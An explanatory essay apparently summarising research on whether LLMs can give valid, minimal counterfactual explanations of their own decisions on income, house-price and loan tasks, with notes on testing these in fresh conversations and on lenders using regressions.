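A refused loan applicant might ask an LLM what would have led it to approve the loan, instead of asking for its weights. The answer is a self-generated counterfactual, an altered case that, according to the LLM, would have changed its decision. In principle, it is simple to test by submitting the altered case in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had LLMs predict whether a person's income, a house's price or a patient's risk of heart disease was in the higher category, using two to four features for each task. They collected each LLM's answer for every possible combination of feature values, up to 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. A counterfactual, meaning an altered version of the input, is valid if it changes the LLM's answer and minimal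 if no smaller change would do so.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 gave a valid one every time, but mostly because it made huge changes. Asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over 1.5 million dollars, it gave the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, which doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the LLMs changed too little. On the income task, average validity across seven LLMs fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the LLMs found the exact minimal change only 15% of the time.

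Neither arithmetic nor inconsistency was the main obstacle for the stronger LLMs. The model o3 always picked the closest of four candidate houses correctly. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. The researchers also read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning and found that it treated the decision as an outside model's and never reasoned about what it would answer itself. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

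An earlier study shows why the test needs a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on tasks that included income prediction and yes-or-no decisions about loans and medical treatment. On the income task, 67% of Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactuals were valid in a new conversation, compared with 99% when the conversation still contained the original answer and the request for a counterfactual. Mistral Small's rate rose from 53% to 99%. The LLM had just written that a change would alter its answer, and it then answered consistently with that claim. On the yes-or-no decisions, however, Llama's rate fell from 90% to 77%.

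For the logistic regression, a short calculation from the formula gives the income at which the decision would change. An LLM that makes the decisions itself has no such formula, but a program could find that income by submitting the application to the LLM at a series of incomes and noting where the decision changes. This is more reliable than asking the LLM to predict the result.

### What applies to a separate linear model

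An LLM that explains the loan formula has the weights in its prompt, so if it gets the direction of an effect wrong, it has misreported information it was given. An LLM that explains its own decision may have no usable access to what drove that decision, as with the early Qwen model, and more careful instructions can't give it that access. Poor self-reports are therefore weak evidence that an LLM would misreport a table of weights, and accurate reports of a table are no reason to trust its explanations of its own decisions.

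In both tasks, an LLM can always give a plausible general account instead of a faithful one. It can let its expectations override a weight it has been given, and it can describe the usual causes of diabetes when asked about its own predictions. Such accounts can still be useful. In the simulatability tests, an LLM's explanations helped readers predict its answers, but a different LLM's explanations helped nearly as much.

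Studies of loan letters could adapt Plunkett and colleagues' control by also testing the LLM without showing it the weights. If it gets 90% of the directions right without seeing the weights, a score of 95% with them shows little about whether it read them.

A lender that uses an LLM to decide could also fit a logistic regression to the LLM's past decisions and have the LLM describe the regression's weights. The letters would then be easy to check, but only against the regression. If that regression matched the LLM's decisions as often as Freedman and Toni's did, it would predict the opposite decision for about one applicant in five, and its weights could not explain the LLM's decisions on those applicants. The lender could avoid this mismatch by letting the regression make the decisions and using the LLM only to word the letters.
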